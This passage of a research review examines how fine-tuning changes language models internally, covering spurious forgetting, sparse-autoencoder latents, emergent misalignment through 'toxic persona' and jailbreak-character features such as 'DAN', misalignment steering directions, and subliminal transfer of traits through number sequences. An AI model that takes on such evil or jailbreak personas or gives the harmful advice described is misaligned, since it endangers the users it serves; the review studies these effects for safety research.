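### Losses that reverse

Some lost skills come back too easily for merged features to be a good explanation of the loss. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes a controlled experiment in which accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 training steps. Briefly retraining the model on half of the old examples showed that it still held the knowledge needed for the other half. If fine-tuning had merged the features that distinguish one fact from another, retraining on some facts should have done little to restore the rest.

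In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found that a transformer partly recovered forgotten facts without any retraining on old data. They pretrained it on two sets of facts, A and B, about invented people, then fine-tuned it on new people whose facts overlapped only with set B. Recall of set A collapsed, partly returned as fine-tuning continued, and then declined slowly.

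A simplified memory model helps explain the three stages. As in knowledge editing, each fact has a key, but here all the keys have a common part. In the notation of Palit and colleagues, the key for fact $i$ is

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i,$$

where $\mu$ is the common direction, $e_i$ is a random direction specific to the fact, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the common part. The overlap between two keys is then close to $\alpha$, plus a small term of either sign from the random parts. Training on new facts pushes all the old ones the same way through the common part, toward the new answers. This hides the old facts but leaves their arrangement mostly intact. Once the model has learned the new facts, the normalization in the network reverses much of the push.

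The small random overlaps largely cancel at first, but the changes they cause accumulate and gradually erode individual facts. In terms of the reading factor, the sudden, mostly reversible loss comes from what the inputs share, and these incidental overlaps contribute to the slow, lasting loss.

Palit and colleagues tested the explanation by subtracting the common shift, which eliminated the collapse in their transformer. In a pretrained language model, removing one direction from each weight update restored recall of old facts without reducing accuracy on the new ones. A shared push toward new answers would also explain why Mistral drifted toward "yes" and "no", so the drift does not favor feature merging over this simpler account.

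### Unrelated latents that change

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for collateral changes inside a model. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B on math problems, sentence inference (whether one sentence follows from another), refusals of harmful requests, and tool calling. Activations before and after training had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96. The latents from an SAE trained on the original model diverged much more, with a similarity as low as 0.557 in layer 22 of 26 after training on sentence inference.

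The contrast is less surprising than it looks because a cosine of 0.96 is an angle of about 16 degrees, which can be a large change compared with the contribution of one feature. Latents also have thresholds, so a small change in activations can turn one on or off.

To find out which latents changed, Chopra calculated the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the activations. He then moved the original activations a typical distance along each direction and recorded which latents switched on or off. For the directions that switched unusually many latents, he took the ten that switched most often and looked up their automatically written descriptions. A language model sorted the descriptions into seven classes: persona, structure, code, reasoning, safety, multilingual and collateral. The collateral class covers odd or very specific topics and is the default for any latent that seems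 unrelated to an assistant's abilities.

Chopra repeated this with dictionaries of about 16,000, 65,000 and 262,000 latents. The share classed as collateral was:

| Fine-tuning task | Layer | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents | 262,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 22 | 42.5% | 26.0% | 12.0% |
| Refusals | 22 | 40.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Math | 22 | 36.7% | 33.3% | 15.0% |
| Sentence inference | 22 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 30.0% |
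| Tool calling | 7 | 70.0% | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Refusals | 7 | 26.7% | 23.3% | 20.0% |
| Math | 7 | 30.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Sentence inference | 7 | 20.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% |

In layer 22, the share was lower with the widest dictionary than with the narrowest for three of the four tasks. Layer 7 showed no consistent trend. Each percentage comes from only 10 to 50 latents, so the drop from 40% to 10% for refusals is a change from four latents to one. Only the drop for tool calling, from 17 of 40 latents to 6 of 50, is hard to attribute to chance.

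Within each row of the table, only the dictionary changes, not the network or its fine-tuning, so the differences must come from the measurement. A narrow dictionary may have to use one latent for several features. Suppose one latent responds to both brackets in code and football scores, but its description mentions only football. Tool-calling training that affects brackets would switch this latent, which would look like damage to an unrelated feature. A wider dictionary could give brackets their own latent, and the apparent entanglement would disappear. Chopra suggests this explanation and uses the widest dictionary for his main results.

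The way latents were selected could produce some of the same trend. Chopra always took the top ten latents for each direction, which is a much stricter choice from 262,000 latents than from 16,000. The selection method matters even within one dictionary. For math in layer 22 of the widest dictionary, 3 of the 20 latents that switched most often were collateral, compared with 7 of the 10 whose directions were closest to the main change.

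The "collateral" label is also a poor measure of spillover. It depends on whether a latent seems relevant to assistants in general, so a code latent that changes during math training does not count as collateral. Chopra also measured the changes on held-out examples of the fine-tuning task itself, but lost skills show up on other tasks. The study does not report how common collateral descriptions are in the whole dictionary. If half of all latents would receive the label, a share of 12% would mean that fine-tuning mostly left unrelated features unchanged. Shifting the activations by the same amount in random directions would provide a baseline.

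## What changes inside models that become broadly misaligned

Chopra's comparison finds latents that change during fine-tuning but does not test whether any of them affect behavior. Studies of emergent misalignment usually add that test. Researchers compare a model before and after training on harmful data, pick out the directions that changed most, and push the activations along those directions to see whether misalignment appears or goes away.

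### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained their SAE on the base version of GPT-4o, which had been pretrained but not yet trained to act as an assistant, because they expected the representations behind broad generalization to form during pretraining. The SAE reconstructs each activation vector using only 64 of its 2.1 million latents. The researchers ran 44 test prompts through the chat version of GPT-4o and through copies fine-tuned on harmful data, then calculated how much each latent's average activation rose after fine-tuning.

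The latents are numbered by their average rise over nine misaligned models, so latent #1 rose the most. Each of the top 1,000 was tested by steering, which means adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations at every token. Ten latents caused the most misalignment at strengths that left no more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

The strongest of the ten was latent #10, which the researchers call the "toxic persona". In pretraining text, it activates most on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat logs, it activates on jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training), especially those that ask the model to play a character. Steering the original GPT-4o toward this latent made it answer like a comically evil character, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. The change in its activation also separated all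 the misaligned models from all the aligned ones in the main comparison.

Most of the other nine latents concern sarcasm, satire or fiction. The toxic persona latent increases recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, whereas a satire latent can cause factual errors. No fine-tuned model's mix of bad behavior matched the effect of any single latent. Broad misalignment in GPT-4o therefore seems to involve several features, which different datasets strengthen to different degrees. Training on insecure code produced the most distinctive pattern, although the toxic persona latent was active there too.

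The toxic persona can become more active before a model's answers change. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad code or bad health advice, while the misalignment score was still zero. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data was bad. The early rise is consistent with both a shared feature and incidental overlap, because in either case a small increase in activation may not be enough to change an answer.

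Some evidence for personas does not depend on an SAE. The team used reinforcement learning to reward versions of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for giving bad advice. These models mentioned characters other than ChatGPT in their written reasoning on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for good advice did. The characters included "AntiGPT" and "DAN" (short for "Do Anything Now"), a well-known jailbreak persona.

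### Assistant features that weaken

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* applied the same method to the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most. Strengthening some of them made the misaligned models behave well again. Strengthening the latent whose activation fell most worked best, reducing both misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in every misaligned model. In web text, this latent activates on clear explanatory writing. In conversations, it is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's reply, so OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona".

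Most of the ten best latents for restoring alignment concern answers or advice. One of the others responds to notices of grief and remorse. The words closest to its direction include "sadly" and "unfortunately", which are also common in polite refusals, so this description may miss its function in the model.

The rise in misaligned personas and the fall in the assistant persona could be partly the same change. In toy networks, features that never occur together tend to point in opposing directions, and a villain persona and a helpful assistant persona could be such a pair. Shifting the model's activations toward the villain would then lower the measured strength of the assistant persona, even if nothing else suppressed it.

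However, the two groups of latents are not simply opposites, because steering away from the assistant latents causes misalignment less readily than steering toward the misaligned ones. Many of the latents that restored alignment had only a limited ability to cause misalignment when steered the other way. OpenAI describes the misaligned personas as driving misalignment and the assistant features as protecting against it. The cosine similarities between the two groups would help show how much of the fall comes from overlap.

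### Similar features in smaller models

Two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, show a similar pattern after training on bad medical advice. Each model's SAE has about 131,000 latents, and the 200 closest to the average change in activations include several related to misalignment. In Llama, these include one latent for jailbreaks that ask for an evil character and another for emotional manipulation. In Qwen, they include latents for cruelty, fictional villains and sarcasm. Removing ten such latents from a single layer lowers the rate of misaligned answers in each model but does not eliminate it.

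Features for villains, jailbreak characters and sarcasm appear in more than one of GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen. This is evidence against chance overlap, because different companies pretrained these models and accidental overlaps should differ between them.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the researchers selected latents for their relevance to misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), which applies the OpenAI method to other models, describes its selection explicitly. It ranks the 200 latents that rise most and the 200 that fall most in each domain, then selects from them by hand, favoring those whose descriptions mention jailbreaks, harmful content, deception or a mocking tone. This is a reasonable way to find useful latents, but latents selected for their meanings cannot show that the changes follow meaning.

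The GPT-4o study selected latents by their effect rather than their description, but its selection has a similar problem. Nine latents rose more than the toxic persona latent, and none of them made the final ten. To be included, a latent had to cause misalignment when steered, so one for an unrelated topic would have been excluded however much it rose. A fairer test would classify all 1,000 candidates and compare them with the rest of the dictionary. If incidental overlap is the explanation, most of the candidates should be unrelated to harm.

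Harmless fine-tuning can also strengthen these features. In Llama, many of the misalignment latents rose after training on good medical advice, though less than after bad advice. Some of the rise may therefore come from fine-tuning weakening the original chat training, regardless of the new data's content. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* uses a comparison in which changes caused by the topic alone cancel out.

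### A common direction for misalignment

In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues looked for a single misalignment direction instead of a list of latents. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo's team took a misaligned model's average activations on its misaligned answers and subtracted the average on its aligned answers. Steering the original model along the resulting direction made it misaligned, and removing that direction from many other misaligned models made them more aligned. Li and colleagues report that the directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

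In a residual stream 5,120 wide, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.014, so 0.8 is almost sixty times the chance level. But incidental overlap between features could also produce a similarity this high. Each direction separates misaligned from aligned answers, so it reflects how the model represents malicious answers, however training made them more common. If insecure code and bad medical advice each made malicious answers more common through a different accidental overlap, the two fine-tuned models would probably still represent those answers in much the same way, because they started from the same model.

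Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, note that Soligo's transfers stayed within one Qwen2.5-14B chat model and its fine-tuned versions. They took a misalignment direction from one Qwen2.5-32B model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% when they added random directions instead. This shows the direction survives differences in later training, but it does not rule out chance overlap, because pretraining would have given both models most of the same overlaps.

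Drake and Eberstadt also found signs of more than one direction. A persona vector they built without their evaluation data caused broad misalignment too, though it overlapped only modestly with their main direction. Removing a model's own misalignment direction cut its misalignment after openly harmful training from 21% to 10%. They therefore describe the persona as partly shared and structured rather than a single universal axis.

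The change also depended on the fine-tuning method. After training on insecure code, Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time with a LoRA adapter but only 0.3% with full fine-tuning. On the original test prompts, the adapters moved activations toward the misalignment direction (cosine 0.17 at rank 1), while full fine-tuning of the chat model moved them slightly away (cosine −0.10). On a separate set of prompts, activations moved away from that direction in every version of the chat model, most of all with full fine-tuning. Openly harmful medical advice caused broad misalignment even with full fine-tuning, so the effect does not require an adapter. A low-rank adapter can create overlap between inputs that the original network separates, which might contribute to the difference on insecure code.

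#### Datasets without a common direction

Li and colleagues extracted directions in the same way from models trained on more varied data. One dataset contains unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the datasets as code while keeping the content, so that a question about music became a request for a function that returns the answer. The average cosine similarities across layers were:

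| Model | Training data compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

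The directions agree when both datasets look like ordinary conversation, and mostly disagree when one of them looks like code. The direction for medical advice has a similarity of only 0.46 with the direction for a version of the same dataset, so the extracted direction must contain more than malice. Removing directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice also supports this conclusion. Removing the model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction extracted from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

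A low cosine between two directions does not prove that they have no feature in common. Let $p$ be a shared feature, and let $q$ and $r$ be parts specific to each dataset, with all three perpendicular and of length 1. If the two extracted directions are

$$d_1 = a\,p + \sqrt{1-a^2}\,q, \qquad d_2 = b\,p + \sqrt{1-b^2}\,r,$$

then their cosine similarity is $ab$. With $a = b = 0.4$ it is 0.16, close to the value for financial advice and insecure code. The value of −0.04 needs a smaller shared part or specific parts that oppose each other. The increase to 15.28% is harder to explain with a shared feature, unless the insecure-code direction also contains something that was restraining the medical model.

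The changes from two fine-tuning runs can have a high cosine similarity even if more than one feature is involved. If both runs strengthen the same ten perpendicular features in the same proportions, their changes have a cosine of 1. This possibility is relevant to GPT-4o, where the OpenAI team found ten latents with different effects.

Li and colleagues also argue that the fine-tuned models do not switch completely to an evil persona. These models were less misaligned on prompts further from the training data, but the original models showed no consistent decline when given a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation, to act evil. This is evidence against a persona that is equally active on all prompts. A shared feature could still produce the decline in the fine-tuned models if training strengthens it most on inputs similar to the training data, as the reading factor in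 the weight-update formula predicts.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but this was largely due to a difference in response length. Once the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Comparisons of activations could also pick up such surface differences unless the datasets match in length and format.

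### Persona subspaces before and after training

Nadaf looked for a persona representation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran each response through the model twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. The response was the same both times, so the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf took the four main directions of this difference for each of four domains: code, medicine, finance and sports.

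The sets of directions overlapped substantially between domains. Their average squared cosine, which is 0 for perpendicular sets and 1 for identical ones, was 0.513, compared with 0.00078 for random sets. A value of 0.513 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

But the same experiment shows that overlap far above chance is weak evidence for a shared feature, because directions for distinct properties in a real model can also overlap far more than random directions do. Nadaf also extracted directions for writing style, such as formal or casual. These overlapped across domains at 0.801, even more than the persona directions did. The combined persona directions overlapped with the combined style directions at 0.182, more than 100 times the chance level of about 0.0016. Yet recklessness and informality are different properties, though they probably occur together in text.

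Adding the persona directions to the original model made it misaligned. The share of misaligned answers rose with the strength of the intervention, reaching 45.4%, compared with 27.7% for a fine-tuned model on the same test. Adding a random vector of the same size had no effect. Removing the directions from an already misaligned model eliminated only 36% of its misalignment. The rest may depend on other directions, or the removal may have been too weak.

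Nadaf then measured how fine-tuning moves the activations. Three models, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports recommendations, shifted in nearly the same direction. The similarity between their shifts was 0.90 after Nadaf subtracted a component common to the models. Random adapters processed in the same way gave 0.11, which is a fairer baseline than the theoretical value of 0.014.

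This is better evidence for a shared feature than Soligo's common direction, which comes from comparing good and bad answers, because it compares the changes that training made. If incidental overlap caused the spillover, each dataset should mainly move the features of its own topic, so the changes should differ between datasets. The main weakness is that all three datasets contain advice. Insecure code is the obvious dataset to add, since Li and colleagues found that it gave a different misalignment direction.

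#### Overlap in the weights

The shared change is harder to find in the weights. When Nadaf translated the persona directions into weight directions, these accounted for only 0.3% of the change from fine-tuning, and removing that part did not reduce misalignment. The translation may be the problem, because the resulting directions overlapped with the weight direction that affects misalignment about as much as random directions would. A different set of eight weight directions contained about a hundred times as much of the change as expected, but Nadaf built that set from the fine-tuned models' own weight changes, so some concentration was inevitable.

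Nadaf also measured the overlap between the first training step and the weight change that would most increase the model's preference for misaligned answers on unrelated prompts. Their cosine was 0.0192 for insecure code, 0.0233 for harmless chat, and about 0.000003 for a random direction. When the requests said the same code was for teaching, the effect of the step fell by about 7%. Most of the overlap is therefore unrelated to harmful intent.

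Longer training gave a similar result. A mixture of bad data from four domains raised the average log-probability of misaligned answers by 128 nats (natural-log units), and a matched harmless mixture raised it by 115. But the model trained on bad data gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the model trained on harmless data. The large increase common to both runs therefore had little effect on behavior, which makes log-probability a poor measure of spillover without a harmless control.

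*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) fine-tuned a model on misaligned answers in one of five made-up domains, and the misalignment spread more to the other domains on tasks the model had already learned well. The paper suggests that well-learned tasks use computations shared across domains. Incidental overlap between features doesn't obviously explain this result, and may predict the opposite, since the most common features in toy networks had the smallest overlaps.

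### Neurons that fine-tuning reuses

Researchers can also study these changes without an SAE by examining individual neurons. A neuron in a transformer's feedforward layers adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They study models with emergent misalignment, backdoors (hidden behaviors that a trigger sets off), or traits picked up through subliminal learning. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining.

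Reuse of existing neurons fits the idea that harmful training strengthens an existing persona. But it would also count as reuse if fine-tuning made a neuron that already helped write insecure code more active. To explain the spillover, we also need to know why the same neuron affects unrelated answers.

A shared feature can be hard to tell from an accidental one. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. If training on password cracking changed this neuron's output, the model's answers about the Bible could change too. The neuron has a single feature if we describe it by its output, the name "John", but the link is accidental if we describe it by topic.

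Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, so accidental mixing within one neuron's output seems rare. Features can still overlap between neurons because the vectors that different neurons add need not be perpendicular.

### Why one latent may not be one feature

These findings make purely accidental overlap an unlikely main cause of emergent misalignment. The toxic persona latent had the tenth-largest increase among the 2.1 million latents in GPT-4o. If 1,000 of those latents could cause misalignment through steering, and training strengthened latents regardless of meaning, the chance that any of the 1,000 would rank in the top ten would be about 0.5%. The figure of 1,000 is a guess, but the chance stays below 5% even with 10,000 such latents.

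It is harder to rule out that the features are separate and lie close together because they occur in the same text. Their meanings would also fit the behavior, and separately trained models could show the same pattern.

An SAE may represent two such features with a single latent. Let their directions $w_a$ and $w_b$ have length 1 and cosine similarity $c$, and suppose the features usually appear together at equal strength. One latent along their sum can reconstruct the pair as well as two latents can. An SAE with only 64 active latents per token has a reason to choose the single latent, because this leaves another free for something else. The merged latent's cosine similarity with each original direction is

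$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}.$$

This is 0.87 if $c$ is 0.5, and still 0.71 if the two features are perpendicular. Steering along the merged latent strengthens both features. The effect of the toxic persona on behavior therefore shows that its direction matters, but not that the direction belongs to a single feature.

SAEs can also make the opposite error by splitting one feature across several latents. Several of the ten latents in GPT-4o concern sarcasm, and their directions are the most similar of the ten. The OpenAI team found the ten latents significantly more alike than random ones, but not equivalent. They could be parts of one broad feature, or separate features that the network represents with similar directions.

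In a related error, called absorption, a specific latent takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. For example, a latent for malice might not respond to malicious code because a latent for exploits already includes the malice. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that insecure code does not involve the malice feature.

Common SAE scores do not answer these questions. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations. A latent can therefore have a convincing description without matching a feature the network uses. Steering provides stronger evidence because it tests an effect on behavior, but if the steering vector combines several features, steering cannot separate their effects.

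### Measurements that could separate sharing from overlap

A better test would estimate the directions for vulnerable code and malice separately. Researchers could find the code direction by comparing vulnerable with secure code, both written for a security class so that neither involves malice. They could find the malice direction by comparing malicious answers with kind ones, none of which contain code. If the two directions are nearly perpendicular but training on insecure code still makes the model malicious, overlap between these features is not the cause. The cause could instead be a feature for malicious characters, especially if it is active when the assistant gives vulnerable code to an unsuspecting user and inactive when the code is for a security class.

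If $v$ and $m$ have a high cosine similarity $c$, the next step is to steer with the part of $v$ that is perpendicular to $m$:

$$u = \frac{v - c\,m}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}.$$

With $c = 0.8$, this direction $u$ has a cosine of 0.6 with $v$ and 0 with $m$. If vulnerable code and malice are separate features, steering along $u$ should produce vulnerable code without malice. If they are one feature, $u$ contains only estimation error and should have no consistent effect on either behavior. The same test could show whether the two misalignment directions that Drake and Eberstadt found have separate effects.

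Researchers could also pretrain models of different widths on the same text and measure the cosine $c$ in each. If there are two features, $c$ should fall as width increases, and spillover should fall with it. If $c$ stayed high, there could still be two features, because some related features still overlapped in the wider word-recovery networks. Researchers would therefore still need to run the perpendicular steering test on the widest model.

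## Traits that spread through unrelated training data

In subliminal learning, a student model can pick up a teacher model's preference for owls by training on number sequences the teacher generated. Insecure code and malicious answers have enough in common to share a feature, but number sequences have no obvious connection to owls, so if incidental overlap between features matters anywhere in language models, it should matter here.

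### Owls in number sequences

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. They told a teacher model in its system prompt that it loved owls, then asked it to continue short lists of numbers. After discarding replies that contained anything but numbers, they trained a student model on the rest, without the system prompt. The student started from the same model as the teacher. When asked for its favorite animal, it named owls more often than it had before training. Misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

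*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example, in which the prompt lists 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, and the teacher's continuation begins 654, 823, 571, 298. In one of the paper's experiments, a Qwen2.5-7B student trained on 25,800 sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats named cats as its favorite animal 87% of the time. The effect is sometimes weaker. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), Cloud's team found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but in the same Qwen model only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes.

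A trait normally transfers from teacher to student only if the two models share an initialization, which for language models means the same pretrained weights. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that the original study found no transfer between different starting models. Feng's team and others have since found weak transfer between them.

This dependence is good evidence that the link between owls and numbers is arbitrary. If the numbers had a meaning related to owls, a student built on a different model should be able to learn the link too. But if the link comes from chance overlaps, a separately pretrained student would connect the same numbers with something else, or with nothing in particular.

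However, an arbitrary link could also form in a network with enough dimensions to represent every feature separately. The network's random starting weights could weakly connect an owl feature to the outputs for certain numbers, and pretraining might never remove the connection because it does so little harm.

### Token entanglement

Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, trace the link to the model's output layer, where each token in the vocabulary has a vector that determines its score. With tens of thousands of tokens and only a few thousand dimensions, some of these vectors must overlap. A change that raises one token's score therefore also raises the scores of tokens with overlapping vectors, an effect they call token entanglement.

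In one example, "owl" is entangled with "087". The system prompt makes "owl" more likely, even while the teacher is writing numbers. This slightly raises the score of "087", which then appears more often in the teacher's sequences. Training on those sequences raises the student's score for "087" and, through the same entanglement, its score for "owl".

Two random vectors in thousands of dimensions barely overlap, as a reader of the post objected, but a calculation shows that many small overlaps can add up. Suppose a model has 4,096 dimensions and a separate token for each of 1,000 numbers, with random token vectors of length 1. The cosine similarity between "owl" and a typical number is then about 0.016 in size, and the largest of the 1,000 similarities is about 0.05. If the system prompt raises the score for "owl" by 10, it raises the score for the number most similar to "owl" by about 0.5.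 That number would then appear about 165 times in 100,000 sampled numbers instead of 100.

If the student learned only this one change, its score for "owl" would rise by just 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.025. But the teacher's preference shifts the scores of all 1,000 numbers, some up and some down. Let $w$ be the vector for "owl", and let $P$ project onto the space that the number vectors span. The smallest change to the student's activations that reproduces every shift is $10Pw$. It raises the score for "owl" by

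$$10\,(w \cdot Pw) \approx 10 \times \frac{1000}{4096} \approx 2.4,$$

which multiplies the odds of "owl" by about 11. In a student with independently drawn token vectors, the same number shifts would move the score for "owl" by only about 0.1, up or down.

The overlaps add up because the push toward "owl" determined the sign of every shift in the data. Insecure code has no such built-in alignment with unrelated behavior. Strong subliminal learning therefore does not imply that incidental overlap is strong in emergent misalignment.

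The calculation also predicts that doubling the model's width would halve the gain, from 2.4 to 1.2, if the vectors stayed random. The vectors for actual number tokens probably resemble one another, which would make them span less of the space and reduce the gain.

#### Evidence against a link between single tokens

Zur's explanation is hard to apply to some of the models that show the effect. Zhao and Zhong (2026) point out in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that Qwen2.5-7B splits even a two-digit number into two tokens. The model therefore has no single token for "087" that could be entangled with "owl", although overlaps between "owl" and individual digits could still matter.

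Removing the entangled tokens from the data did not stop students from picking up the trait either, in an experiment by Schrodi and colleagues cited in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). Schrodi's team found the signal at a few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers.

Blank and colleagues report that a student with a preference for cats never names them as its least favorite animal. If training had only raised the score for "cat", the student should give that answer more often. It is still unclear how much of the teacher's attitude the student learns. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that the usual teachers all like the animal they are tested on, so these experiments cannot separate a preference for an animal from a tendency to mention it.

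Zhao and Zhong compared several explanations on the same data. For sets of 30 colors, cities, animals or trees, they trained a student for each teacher preference and measured how much every other preference in the set changed. Three measures based on entangled tokens had correlations between −0.13 and 0.44 with these changes. A measure based on the teacher's activations had higher correlations in all twelve settings, from 0.35 to 0.81. The entanglement measures improved when the researchers replaced two-digit numbers with items that are single tokens, but they still performed worse than the activation measure.

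### A prediction from output geometry

The output layer can still pass on a preference through overlap, at least in an experiment designed to isolate this effect. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (June 2026) trained a teacher model to favor one token, such as "seven". The student model learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every token except that one, so any rise in its probability for "seven" had to come from changes to the other tokens.

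Training ignored the score for "seven", so the token's output vector did not affect how the rest of the student changed. Madl could therefore train one student and then compute the score for "seven" with 27 different output vectors. He had measured beforehand how much each vector overlapped with the token's closest neighbors. When a vector was perpendicular to those neighbors, the preference did not transfer at all. With the other vectors, the score generally rose more when the overlap was larger (rank correlation 0.73).

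The expression $a(w_i \cdot w_j)$ predicts this result, and a difference between students cannot explain it because the student stays the same. But the neighbors of "seven" are mostly other number words, such as "eight" and "nine", so the test shows that overlap can carry a preference without showing that the overlap is incidental. Other models trained on similar text probably also place number words close together, so this kind of leakage should depend less on a shared starting point than the link between owls and numbers does.

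### One direction through the whole network

Blank and colleagues explain subliminal learning by a single steering vector. They calculated this vector as the average difference between the teacher's activations with and without the system prompt about its favorite animal. When they added the vector to the original model as it wrote numbers, the resulting data passed on the preference without any system prompt. Removing the vector from a teacher with the prompt eliminated nearly all of the transfer.

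After training, the student had a similar vector. When the researchers reset the student's activations along this vector to their original values, more than half of the new preference disappeared. Vectors with no clear meaning, including random ones, also passed from teacher to student but did not produce a recognizable trait. This may explain why preferences for some animals transfer and others do not. Across 16 animals, the preferences that transferred best tended to be those whose vectors worked best for steering the original model (correlation 0.75).

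On this account, the vector makes the model like owls, which fits the vector's meaning, and also shifts the numbers the model writes in a way specific to that model. To test the effect on numbers, Blank and colleagues added preference vectors to Qwen and OLMo models and measured how well each model predicted number sequences. A model's own vector helped it predict numbers it had written with that preference, but OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

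This account extends the calculation for "owl" and "087" to the whole network. A direction for liking owls can affect the numbers the model writes through any later layer that responds to it, so no single number has to be entangled with the word "owl". Incidental overlap is one reason a layer that helps write numbers might respond to that direction. Blank and colleagues did not measure how much of the response comes from crowding, and they acknowledge that the vector does not explain the whole effect.

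The preferences that students pick up also track meaning more closely than the training numbers do. Zhao and Zhong found that a teacher that loves emerald can make a student favor green more than emerald. After training on numbers from a teacher that loves vermilion, the student's average log-probability for "red" rose by 10.89 nats and that for "vermilion" by only 0.16. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own preference. Groups of related preferences affected one another in broadly similar ways across five models from different families, although each student started from the same weights as its teacher.

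Subliminal learning can thus combine an arbitrary link with a meaningful one. The numbers shift the student toward a general region of colors through connections specific to the model, and related colors then become more likely together. If emergent misalignment worked like this, an earlier step could still involve an arbitrary link even though the resulting content is consistently nasty. But insecure code is more directly connected to malice, so there is less need to assume an arbitrary link.

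### The LoRA objection

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. They trained Qwen and Gemma students on sets of 10,000 number sequences, using adapters of many ranks. Transfer was weak at very low and very high ranks and strongest in between. A preference for cats transferred most at rank 8, and a preference for eagles at rank 64. Full fine-tuning produced no transfer. If overlaps between features in the pretrained model were enough to cause the effect, it should not depend on an adapter.

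The effect also depended on the system prompt. Nief's team trained a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about its favorite animal, compared with only 0.9% under Qwen's default system prompt.

The researchers then switched the adapter on and off at individual tokens. For students trained with Qwen's default prompt, keeping the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" preserved most of the preference for cats or eagles, while keeping it on everywhere else removed the preference. The reading factor in the weight-update formula explains why this could happen. A question about animals has little in common with a list of numbers, but the system prompt is identical in both cases, so changes learned at its tokens carry over in full. Incidental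 overlap isn't needed to explain this carry-over, though it is still needed to explain why a change that produces the right numbers also produces a preference for wolves. Nief and colleagues describe the preference as "entangled" with the teacher's digits.

Feng and colleagues responded to the claim about rank in November 2026. They pointed out that Nief's team used the same learning rate for every rank, although low-rank adapters in this set-up need a larger one. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily up to rank 256. They chose the rates that gave the most transfer, so their results show how strong the effect can be rather than how strong it usually is.

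More data also made the adapter unnecessary. With 25,800 sequences, a fully fine-tuned student named cats only 3% of the time. With 500,000, the student picked up the preference strongly under full fine-tuning and at every adapter rank tested. Repeating 10,000 sequences up to 40 times did not have the same effect at the higher ranks, so the number of different examples matters more than the number of training steps.

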